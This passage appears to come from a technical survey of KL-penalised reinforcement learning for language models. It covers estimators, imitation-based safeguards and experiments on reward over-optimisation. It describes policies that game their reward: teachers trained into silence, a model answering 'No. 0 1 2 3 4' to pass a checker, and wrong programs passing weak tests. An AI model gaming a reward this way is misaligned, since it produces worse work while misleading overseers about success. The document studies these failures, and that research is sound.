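One reader of Cohen, Hutter and colleagues' online post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected to the premise, arguing that if past rewards show what will score well in a new situation, past behaviour should also show what is normal there. Another replied that rewards generalise further, since curing malaria would deserve a high reward even if some of the steps were unlike anything a person would do. The objection may hold for many real models, but the theorem holds even if the imitator extrapolates normal behaviour well.

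### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, as the base model. The agent they trained wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

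A fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the agent found a strategy that scored so highly that the penalty was negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent never started learning. The researchers therefore built a policy network that enforces a total KL budget for each conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

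The agents learned to send empty replies. The student tended to answer with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The 20-nat agents also replaced double line spacing with single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The 10-nat agents' KL budget was too small to make that change or to guarantee an empty answer, but they used almost all of it moving towards silence, with moderate success.

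A large part of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The network's design may have contributed to the early divergence. Before training, the network is set up to use a sixteenth of its remaining divergence budget on each token, which would use nearly two thirds of the total in 16 tokens.

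A second test gives better evidence that a one-off divergence from the base model can change a whole episode. The researchers retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty replies stayed about equally frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents, whereas they should have become less frequent if length diluted the effect. Twenty nats over 512 tokens average only 0.04 nats per token, so the per-token divergence can be small even when the policy has abandoned the base model's behaviour almost from the start.

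GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% margins of error are about 5 points or less. Neither agent was catastrophic, but each made the teacher worse and simpler while optimising for pleasant replies.

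It is less certain that the agents did something the demonstrator would not. An agent that is always silent can stay within 10 nats of Mixtral only if Mixtral gives that silence a probability of at least e^-10, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student in that many real conversations, so they infer that the agent is further from the demonstrator than from Mixtral.

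But the 10-nat agents were not always silent. By the KL formula for rare sets, a 10-nat agent can be silent in half its conversations if the base model is silent with a probability of only one in two billion. A 20-nat agent can always be silent if that probability is one in 485 million. Real text might well contain silence at those rates, especially as the web includes blank scripts and forms as well as conversations.

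The experiment also did not test the theorem's premise that policies with nearly the highest possible score are simple. Silence was simple and scored well, but its high score was not what made it simple. In the theorem, the policy has a short description because the program searches for whatever scores highest, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to that search. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can steer a base model into a simple pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence.

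The conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes current systems as too weak to show the theorised failure precisely. That judgement dates from July 2025 and may not hold for later models. Stronger base models could change the result in either direction, since they might predict a teacher's behaviour better but might also continue a simple pattern more readily.

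### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model. They do not blame KL divergence itself, and show that total variation distance, a common alternative, would behave worse. Their replacement is the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model enters the set only if its posterior weight is at least a chosen fraction, the cut-off, of the combined weight of that model and all others at least as probable.

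For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Every density ratio is then at least as large against the imitator as against the demonstrator, so

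KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it. The probability that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most the cut-off divided by that model's prior weight.

The protection goes no further than the demonstrator's own conduct. If the demonstrator occasionally does something harmful, a policy can still make it common.

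Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the employee, and the cut-off was 10^−14. At one point, models in the set gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client ever left.

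The formal guarantee about asking is far weaker than this performance. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking to at most

A (24/w + 12) / c³,

where A is the number of possible actions, w is the true model's prior weight and c is the cut-off. The sum is finite, so requests must eventually become rare. In the toy problem, with equal prior weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 over the whole run.

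The theory also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which is unlikely for real people. Choosing the cut-off requires an estimate of w. If the cut-off is too low, the set includes so many models that their predictions have little in common, and the policy must keep querying the demonstrator.

Most importantly, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. An ensemble of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

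Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that computers can run. It draws an output from one of several models and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the models agree. The acceptance probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to the output, divided by the average across all the models. After R rejections, the method abstains.

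The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe. Suppose two of three models write a hidden security flaw once in a million attempts and the third always does. With s = 2 and R = 10, the method produces the flaw at most once in 100,000 attempts.

The method needs models that give similar probabilities to the same outputs, but even harmless language models may overlap very little. It also doesn't protect against uncertainty that all the models share, only against a minority of bad models. If every model gives the silent teacher a small probability because none was trained on evidence against it, their consensus will too, and an optimiser kept close to that consensus could still amplify it.

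### Base models that are too certain

An imitator can also be too certain in unfamiliar situations, which makes the penalty too strong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots. Their base models were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations to output a normal distribution over movements in each situation. The variance should have grown away from the demonstrations, but it collapsed towards zero.

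For normal distributions with means μ and μ0 and standard deviations σ and σ0, the divergence of the policy from the base model is

log(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²) / (2σ0²) − 1/2.

Suppose the policy's mean movement differs from the base model's by 0.5, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The KL divergence is then 12.5 nats. If the base model's standard deviation, σ0, falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 1,300 nats. The gradient of the penalty grows in proportion to 1/σ0², so training becomes unstable. The policy also incurs a huge penalty for departing from movements that are only the base model's guesses.

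Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect in a task where a robot hand opens a door. They gave several base models the same mean movements, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. With variances from standard neural network methods, including ensembles, the trained policies' success rates peaked at 20% or less and then fell. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, success rates reached nearly 100%. The neural networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum was not enough to prevent the failure.

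The Gaussian process weakens the penalty where there are few demonstrations, while the pessimistic imitator strengthens it and asks for help. Weakening the penalty worked for the robot hand because the reward recorded whether the door had opened, and mistakes in a simulation were harmless. With a learned reward model, a weaker penalty would let the policy explore where the score is likely to be least reliable.

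## How the penalty is computed in training

The KL penalty in the training code can differ from the one in the objective because developers have to estimate the divergence from samples. With one popular method, the penalty pushes only twice as hard against a token that has become a thousand times more likely as it does against a token that has become twice as likely.

Nobody can compute KL(π‖π0) exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible texts of 500 tokens. Training code instead estimates the KL by averaging over sampled outputs, using the probabilities that π and π0 assign to each one.

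### Three estimators

For each sampled output or token, the three common estimators are

k1 = log(π/π0)

k2 = ½ (log(π/π0))²

k3 = π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0).

The first estimator, k1, applies the definition of KL divergence to one sample. It is correct on average, but it varies a lot and is negative whenever the policy makes the sample less likely than the base model does. k2 is wrong on average, though close when the two models are similar. k3 adds π0/π − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy, so k3 is also correct on average, and it is never negative and usually varies less than k1.

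*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared the estimators in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, and k3 had the lowest error overall. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this advantage can disappear when the policy and the base model differ greatly. If an output is a thousand times rarer under the policy than under the base model, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992, so one such sample can dominate a batch.

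### From an estimate to a gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which shows how to change the policy's weights to reduce it. An estimator that gives the right value doesn't necessarily give the right gradient. For any quantity k averaged over the policy's own outputs,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

The first term arises because k itself depends on the policy, and the second because a changed policy samples different outputs.

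If developers subtract βk from the score and treat it as a fixed number, training follows only the second term of the gradient. If they instead add βk to the loss and differentiate it, training follows only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not account for the sampling.

With k1, the first term is zero. The base model is fixed, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, and its average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. The second term is therefore the whole gradient:

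∇KL(π‖π0) = E[ log(π/π0) ∇log π ].

k1 works in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise to the gradient. Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π0) ∇log π, so k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π0/π) ∇log π. The 1 averages out, as with k1, which leaves −Σ π0 ∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the other direction. (Most papers call KL(π‖π0) the reverse divergence and KL(π0‖π) the forward one, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second.)

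### A token a thousand times likelier

In each case, the penalty's gradient for a sample is a coefficient times ∇log π. A positive coefficient lowers the sampled token's probability, and a negative one raises it. The table gives the coefficient for tokens whose probability has doubled, risen a thousandfold or fallen a thousandfold.

| Estimator and place | Coefficient | π/π0 = 2 | π/π0 = 1,000 | π/π0 = 1/1,000 |
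|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | log(π/π0) | 0.69 | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − π0/π | 0.5 | 0.999 | −999 |
| k3 in reward | π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0) | 0.19 | 5.9 | 992 |

Suppose the base model produces a token once in 10,000 times and the policy now produces it once in 10. Outputs with this token score 0.3 points above the policy's average, and β is 0.1. With k1 in the reward, the penalty is 0.69 points, so training makes the token less likely. With k3 in the loss, the effect is only as strong as a 0.1-point penalty, so training makes the token more likely. If the base model had produced the token once in a billion times, the k1 penalty would be 1.84 points, but the effect of k3 would still be equivalent to 0.1 points.

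This changes the optimum. Take the exploits from earlier, which have a base probability of one in a million and score Δ above everything else, and suppose that a single token determines whether an output is an exploit. When exploits make up a share α of the outputs, they beat the average score by (1 − α)Δ. The k3 loss can offset at most β of that, so if β is below Δ, the share rises until (1 − α)Δ is about β, which gives

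α ≈ 1 − β/Δ.

The formula no longer includes the exploits' base probability. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, exploits make up 75% of outputs, compared with 0.005% under the intended penalty. At β = 0.1 the shares are closer, at 95% and 99.8% respectively. Tang and Munos give the general optimum for this direction as βπ0/(λ − U), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In their simulation, training with the k3 loss approached this policy rather than the exponentially tilted one.

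This example is a worst case, because training code usually computes k3 for each token separately, and the coefficient levels off only when a single token's ratio is large. In the earlier example, where each token of a 500-token response became 2.8% more likely, the two coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.0276 and 0.0272.

With k3 in the reward, the coefficient is positive even for tokens that have become rarer, so the penalty makes them rarer still. In expectation, this method minimises KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) at each token. This difference has no lower bound, because KL(π0‖π) goes to infinity as the policy's probability of a token that the base model produces goes to zero.

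### Training runs with each estimator

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They sampled five responses per prompt and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

The results largely matched what the gradients would suggest. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at some values of β, and its stable runs performed about as well as training with no penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward. It was also stable with k3 in the loss, even though the gradient is wrong in that case.

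Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

Using the same β for both methods does not make their penalties equally strong. Both did better with a smaller β, so k3 in the loss may simply have constrained the model more. A further experiment, which put k3 in both the reward and the loss, gives better evidence that the gradient matters. This combination supplies both terms of the gradient, and the errors cancel. At β = 0.1, it outperformed k3 in the loss alone and had the best results of any method on the science questions.

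*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) makes the same correction within the loss by multiplying k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has gradient ∇log π. Differentiating the product adds the missing term.

Tang and Munos found that the choice matters less when the policy stays close to the base model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence as using the correct gradient. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with a much larger KL divergence at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but the k3 loss made little progress.

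The large negative coefficients of k3 can also destabilise training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators as losses for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. With k3, rare but extreme spikes in the gradient derailed training. With k1, the policy drifted without restraint, and only k2 was stable. Based on the table, we would expect such spikes when the policy samples an output it has become very unlikely to produce.

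None of these experiments measured over-optimisation of a faulty score. Shah and colleagues used a checker they treated as correct, so their results concern stability and accuracy. The 75% share of exploits calculated above therefore remains a prediction.

### Samples from an older policy

The derivations assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, developers often reuse a batch for several updates, or generate text on separate machines that run a slightly older copy of the model. The usual correction weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the penalty needs. According to Liu and colleagues, code that puts the penalty in the loss often omits this correction.

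An imperfect penalty can still stabilise training. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, using samples from older copies of the model. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either the k1 estimate in the reward or the k3 estimate in the loss, at a β of only 0.005.

### Summing over an output or averaging over tokens

The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the code in Lambert's book adds up the log ratios over the output. Other code reports or penalises a per-token average. *KDRL* (2025), which trains a model both to imitate a teacher and to learn from rewards, averages the k3 estimator over all the tokens in a group of responses.

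The penalty is much weaker if developers compute it from the average per-token log ratio instead of the sum. At β = 0.1, an output with a total log ratio of 13.8 over 500 tokens would lose 0.0028 points instead of 1.38. Longer outputs would also be penalised less for the same total log ratio. But if the code also divides the score's part of the loss by the number of tokens, the balance between score and penalty does not change. Published values of β and KL divergence are therefore hard to compare without knowing which convention the code uses.

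A penalty applied token by token in the loss also leaves out the indirect effect of an early token, which can lead the policy into text that the base model would rarely write. The full gradient accounts for this by multiplying each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards, whereas the token-level loss uses only the token's own log ratio. If an output has a total log ratio of 14 spread evenly over 40 tokens, the coefficient for the first token is 14 in the full gradient and 0.35 in the token-level one.

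This matters for behaviour like the silent teacher's, where a few early replies made later silence likely even under the base model. A token-level loss penalises the early replies for their own improbability, but not for any improbable text that follows. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level method. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) likewise derives a penalty in which each token's weight includes the divergence after it.

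### Adjusting β during training

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to steer the divergence to a target first computes the relative error,

e = (measured KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the divergence is 5% above the target, β rises by 0.5%. Because of the 2% limit on each update, doubling β takes at least 35 updates, and a policy that suddenly finds an exploit can move a long way before the penalty catches up.

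The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, even if further divergence would not improve the policy's answers. In the one-in-a-million example with a 2-point advantage, a fixed β of 0.25 leaves exploits at 0.3% of outputs and the divergence at 0.02 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep reducing β to about 0.145, where 48% of the optimal policy's outputs are exploits. The example is extreme because only exploits score higher than the other outputs. A real policy could also use some of the 6 nats to improve its answers.

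### What open training recipes do

Two designs are the most common. PPO, the algorithm used in much early RLHF, traditionally has k1 in the reward. GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, has k3 in the loss. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model, and many later projects copied the design. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO's developers justified k3 by its unbiased value, which does not imply an unbiased gradient. They recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and report that ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, uses k2 in the loss and periodically replaces the base model.

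Other recipes for automatically checked tasks have no penalty. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, an open-source system from 2025, dropped the penalty so that the policy could explore further and training would need less memory. The penalty requires a second model, the base model, to process every sampled output. They also note that the Prime-RL library appears to have removed its KL loss, while verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL still offer k1 in the reward as a setting.

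Their results give some support to both using a penalty and omitting it. Omitting it gave the best result when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, but training without it was unstable in the arithmetic game with older samples.

Automatic checking also weakens one argument for the penalty, because there is no learned reward model whose scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. But under pass-or-fail scoring, a positive β ensures that the optimal policy keeps exploits and honest answers in the base model's proportions. If β is exactly zero, every policy whose outputs always pass is optimal, including one that produces only exploits.

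## What training runs have shown

In experiments with learned reward models, the true score typically rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the base model, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this pattern in 2022, and it also appeared in later experiments with other training methods. The evidence is more mixed on whether the outputs that exploit the proxy are rare under the base model. Some appear to be, but in several experiments the base model already produced them quite often.

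### Curves for the true score

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

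They plotted the results against d = √KL(π‖π0), because for small changes to a policy the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. With the base model's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Elsewhere, α is the exploits' share and β is the penalty coefficient.

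Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β ln d for reinforcement learning, which gives these results:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gold score is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

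Under best-of-n, the gold score would fall back to the base model's level, defined as zero, only after an enormous number of draws. If it peaked at 5 nats, or about 400 draws, it would return to zero at 20 nats, or more than a billion draws.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails close to the base model, where its formula has an infinite slope.

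Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model size, while β fell as the size grew. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β raises it a lot. For example, with made-up values, if α is 1 and β falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the peak moves from 7.4 to 55 nats and the best gold score rises from 1.4 to 2.5. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal failures, in which the reward model scores unfamiliar outputs inaccurately, but this is an inference from the shape of the curves.

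Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, extra comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times gave none.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner, even though a more capable policy might be expected to. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

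### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. Theory predicts this kind of advantage, because the exponentially tilted base model has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL divergence. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy points seem to have been error in the proxy.

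Stopping early can still help, since an unpenalised run may continue well past the peak in true quality. But developers need to choose a penalty coefficient β that stops the policy near that peak, and they can't tell from the proxy score where it is.

The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its departure from the base model. They did not know why this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. The finding is therefore good evidence about their setup, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty can never improve the true score at a given divergence from the base model.

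### Equal divergence, different amounts of optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with log n, while the divergence in reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A best-of-n policy and a reinforcement learning policy that are both 10 nats from the base model may therefore have undergone very different amounts of optimisation, and one may be past its peak gold score while the other is still improving.

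The methods looked more alike, though not identical, when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation that, at about 10 nats, a policy could produce one-in-a-million exploits 76% of the time, compared with 5.8% for best-of-n. The 76% is a maximum, reached only if the policy differs from the base model solely in how often it produces exploits, and real training also changes other behaviour.

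### Direct preference training and rubrics

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on labelled comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the derivation of the tilted optimum. In that derivation, a score equals β log(π/π0) for its optimal policy, plus a constant that cancels between responses to the same prompt. (Here β is again the penalty coefficient.) The reward model's training loss therefore becomes

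−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π0(preferred)] − β log[π(other)/π0(other)] ).

The policy gives every output an implied score, equal to β times the log density ratio, so the outputs with the highest implied scores are those whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with other functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

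For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its base model and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none at the largest size.

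The reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β ln d), fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not show which of the two curves is right.

No reward model scores new outputs during this training, so misjudged samples can't be the direct cause. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to an objective that constrains the model too little. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in each pair in the dataset. It can therefore stay the same while probability moves to outputs that no labeller has compared.

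Training statistics were little help in finding the peak win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied score at picking the preferred response had little or no correlation with the win rate. The log probability of the preferred responses also fell during training, but this does not by itself show a move to strange outputs. Developers usually fine-tune the base model π0 on preferred responses first, so the average log density ratio on such responses is roughly −KL(π0‖π), which is negative for any policy π that differs from π0. The win rate improved at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

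The policies exaggerated length, among other features. Length explained more of the implied score in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. If so, a tight KL budget could worsen errors caused by relying on features such as length, although correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

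The same rise and fall can occur when the proxy score comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical training run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold scores were measured on different benchmarks than the training questions, so the declines may partly reflect overfitting to those questions.

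### Errors on unfamiliar responses

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift, in which a reward model learns from one model's outputs and then scores another's. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this shift affects accuracy.

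One study trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against proxy reward models smaller than the 8-billion-parameter reward model that supplied the gold score. It also trained a model to predict the next token in the data used for the proxy reward model. A response counted as unsupported if this predictor gave any of its tokens zero probability, which in practice meant a probability below some cut-off.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that unsupported responses became more common as training went on. The researchers paired each response with one the initial model had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. In two repeat runs, reported in an appendix, they agreed on 71.6% and 74.8%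 of pairs with supported responses and 62.3% and 59.0% of pairs with unsupported ones.

This result supports the view that reward models are less reliable outside their training data, but it doesn't show that the cause is rarity under the base model. The test compares responses with the reward model's data, not with the base model. Unsupported responses also became more common later in training, when training had been selecting for the proxy's errors for longer, and that alone could lower the agreement. Longer responses are also more likely to include an unsupported token.

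Dai and colleagues also found that, with a KL penalty, the gold score rose reliably only near the initial model, while their own method kept raising it at larger divergences. They conclude that the region within a given KL divergence of the initial model does not match the region where the reward model is accurate.

Exploits may also be quite ordinary text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of responses it classifies as exploiting the reward model, including fluent refusals marked as overly cautious and wordy answers about Christmas and cacti. A policy could produce far too many of these familiar kinds of chatbot response without writing anything strange. We can't tell from these examples alone how probable they were under the base model.

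### Measured likelihoods in instruction following

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a request with a constraint that a program can check. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. When one prompt required exactly five numbers in the response, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Judge models rated this answer 2.00 out of 10 as a response to the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint.

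The researchers then trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to satisfy the checker. On average, the constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. For Qwen3-1.7B, they also tested adding a reward bonus for responses to which the base model assigned high probability. The likelihoods in the table are the base model's average log probability per token, given the request without the constraint.

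| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint score | Answer quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Trained on the checker | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Training on the checker alone moved the policy towards responses that were much less likely under the base model. The geometric mean of their token probabilities fell from 22% to 0.3%. Three pairs of released OLMo 3 models showed the same combination of higher constraint scores, lower quality and lower likelihood after reinforcement learning, though their training also included other tasks.

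But the KL penalty uses the base model's probability given the whole prompt, including the constraint. A list of five numbers may be a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, yet fairly likely when the prompt also includes the constraint that the answer contain five numbers. The measurements therefore show that the answers moved away from the request, but not how rare they were under the base model given the whole prompt.

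Bad responses can also be very predictable. When training included a likelihood bonus, the typical probability of a token rose to 51%, but quality fell further because the policy wrote long, repetitive text. Only 18% of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training.

Even so, these repetitive responses were less probable as whole texts. Multiplying average length by average per-token log-likelihood gives roughly −1,140 nats, compared with −730 before training. A response can therefore be more likely per token and still be rarer as a whole text.

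Yoon and colleagues also trained the same model on the checker with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to 3.98, but the constraint score was 23.0, barely above where it started. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty reduced the damage largely by reducing the effect of training.

### Exploits that were already common

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined wrong programs that pass weak tests. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on these tests and another on a separate set of about 105 tests per task, both without a KL penalty.

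Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and recorded how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These rates predicted where such failures would be rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. An audit classed 48% of the rewarded failures as wrong programs. Many of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

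Training did not make these failures noticeably more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. In two other model families, the share stayed flat or fell, and it did not grow in a longer run of 800 steps. Zhang also sampled the three untrained models on 11 persistent kinds of failure. For 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' accepted failures as of the trained models'.

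The formula for the optimum predicts this result when exploits and honest answers have the same score, although these runs had no KL term. The result is not over-optimisation as defined here, because the true score did not fall. Both copies of the model improved on new tasks, and the one trained on the weak tests finished 0.2 percentage points behind, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points on that gap. The models were small and the runs short, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

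Exploits were also common from the start in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. At the main learning rates, training raised true accuracy from 44% to 97% when the accepted wrong answer differed between prompts, and to 84% when it was the same for all prompts. Accuracy can therefore improve greatly even when exploits are already common, though they may limit the improvement.

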